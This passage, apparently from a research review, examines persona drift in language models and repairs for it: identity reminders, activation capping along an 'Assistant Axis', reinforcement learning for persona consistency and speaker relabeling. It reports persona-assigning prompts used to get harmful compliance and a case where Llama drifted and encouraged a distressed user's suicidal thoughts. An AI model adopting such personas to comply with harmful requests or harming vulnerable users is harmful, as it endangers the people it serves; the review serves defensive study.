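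Testing the two halves of the exchange separately gave a related result. The identity reminder alone raised the score for answers about preferences close to the maximum, but only about 30% of replies to a request for a bare command followed the required format. The example command alone raised that figure to about 95% but didn't change the answers about preferences. If a single underlying character had changed, we might expect restoring it to bring back its other habits too. The model may have used the reminder only as a guide to answering questions about preferences, without any character being restored.

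The exchange stayed in the context, unlike the deleted reminders in the ADHD study, and its effect on answers about preferences was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. Its benefit for output formats had mostly disappeared by then. Under simple dilution, both effects should weaken, though a score near the maximum can hide some weakening.

Ding and colleagues also tried putting the identity text in the system prompt, before the session. The four Claude models then scored between 2.50 and 2.85, slightly below their scores with the corrective exchange. Dilution could explain the lower scores, because the text came earlier in the context, but models may also treat system prompts and user messages differently. The text still kept most of its effect in the earlier position. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 2.57 with it and 0.83 without it.

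### Activation capping

A repair inside the network leaves the conversation's text unchanged. Lu and colleagues developed one called activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the default Assistant. At each token, it updates the activations in a layer as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the difference is +2, the smaller of +2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the difference is −3, so the formula adds 3 × *v*, which raises the position to 10. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum, and it does not change the activations in any other direction.

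To choose the floor, the researchers measured positions in 912,000 replies, some from the default Assistant and some from models playing other roles. They set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile, which was close to the default Assistant's average. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

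The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, and the model did no worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same measures, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

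Capping was also only a partial repair. Without it, such prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35%. Without a persona, the questions produced harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

These prompts set a persona deliberately at the start, so the main result does not concern drift. The evidence on drift comes from individual conversations. In one, Llama talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved steadily away from the Assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this harmful behavior. This shows that capping can work on drift that develops over a conversation, but a few selected cases can't show how often it works.

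Capping has an advantage over reminders as a test because it adds no instruction, evidence or new reply for the model to copy. But it acts on the result of drift, not its cause. Keeping the model's position on the axis above a minimum should help whether the model moved because of a user's messages, its own replies or weak training. All five explanations therefore predict that capping will work, if position on the axis affects behavior.

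Capping tests that condition, and the results are mixed. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations along the same axis, its answers did not recover. But they changed only layer 32, whereas Lu and colleagues capped layers 46 to 53, so the push may have targeted too few layers or the wrong one.

Capping should make drift from an assigned persona worse whichever explanation is correct, because a floor close to the default Assistant would push a model out of a role such as a vampire.

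### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Multi-turn reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The model takes part in whole conversations and is scored on measures of how consistently it keeps its persona. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues used this method in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, it reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

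The reward specifies only the outcome, so the model could have learned any of several habits that produce it. Dilution, persona inference, self-conditioning and the training-length account can therefore all explain an improvement, as they can after training on synthetic long conversations.

The claim that post-training wears off predicts the least benefit from this training, because its effects should wear off too. An improvement that lasted deep into a conversation would be evidence against that claim, though a defender could reply that stronger training takes longer to wear off.

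A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, with the same amount of reward, but reward only one of them for persona consistency. If both improved equally, practice with long conversations would more likely be the reason. If only the copy rewarded for consistency improved, we would know that the reward mattered, but not which internal change had kept the model in character.

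### Repairs that change less

The repair in *SPASM* is more specific because it changes only the speaker labels in a conversation between two models, not the words or their order. The software stores who wrote each message, then gives each model a copy of the history with that model's messages labeled as its own and the rest as its partner's.

The researchers compared this arrangement with a standard joined history in each of three models, using 50 personas and three conversations per persona. They asked each model about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations, and measured how far the meaning of the answers moved from those given before the conversation. Relabeling reduced this drift on every measure except motivation in DeepSeek, where the change was not reliable. The reductions were small, from 0.008 to 0.042 on a scale where zero means no change in meaning.

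The effect on echoing, in which a model adopts its partner's role, was much larger. With the joined history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the new labels, they found none, although a model acting as judge still flagged 3% to 24%.

Simple dilution predicts little improvement from relabeling, because relabeling hardly changes the amount of text. Self-conditioning and persona inference both predict an improvement, because a partner's message should influence the model more when the model treats it as its own earlier reply. The result therefore favors both over dilution as explanations of echoing, but it doesn't favor either one over the other. Relabeling also fixes a fault in how software presents a conversation, and ordinary chat software already labels the user's and the assistant's turns.

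A repair that could isolate dilution would raise attention to the system prompt without adding text. Split-softmax and Xiang's attention bonus both do this, but extra attention can help even if the prompt has lost no influence. In the earlier vampire example, losing 30% of the instruction's influence lowered the log odds from 4 to 1. Later exchanges that supplied 3 points of evidence against the vampire would also lower them to 1, and in either case extra attention worth 3 points would bring them back to 4.

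To separate these cases, researchers could find the smallest boost that cancels the effect of meaningless filler on an assigned persona, then apply it after a real conversation of the same length. This boost should replace only what dilution removed. Strict persona inference predicts that filler has no effect and no boost is needed. If filler weakened the persona and the same boost canceled most of the drift in the real conversation, dilution would be the better explanation. If the boost canceled less of the drift, the result would be harder to interpret, because real text may draw more attention away from the prompt than filler does.

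The experiment would also need a control, such as applying the same boost to an equally long but irrelevant passage beside the persona instruction. None of the tests of reminders, activation caps or training methods includes this comparison. Shortening the conversation history doesn't provide it either, because that removes the model's earlier replies along with the text that competes for attention.
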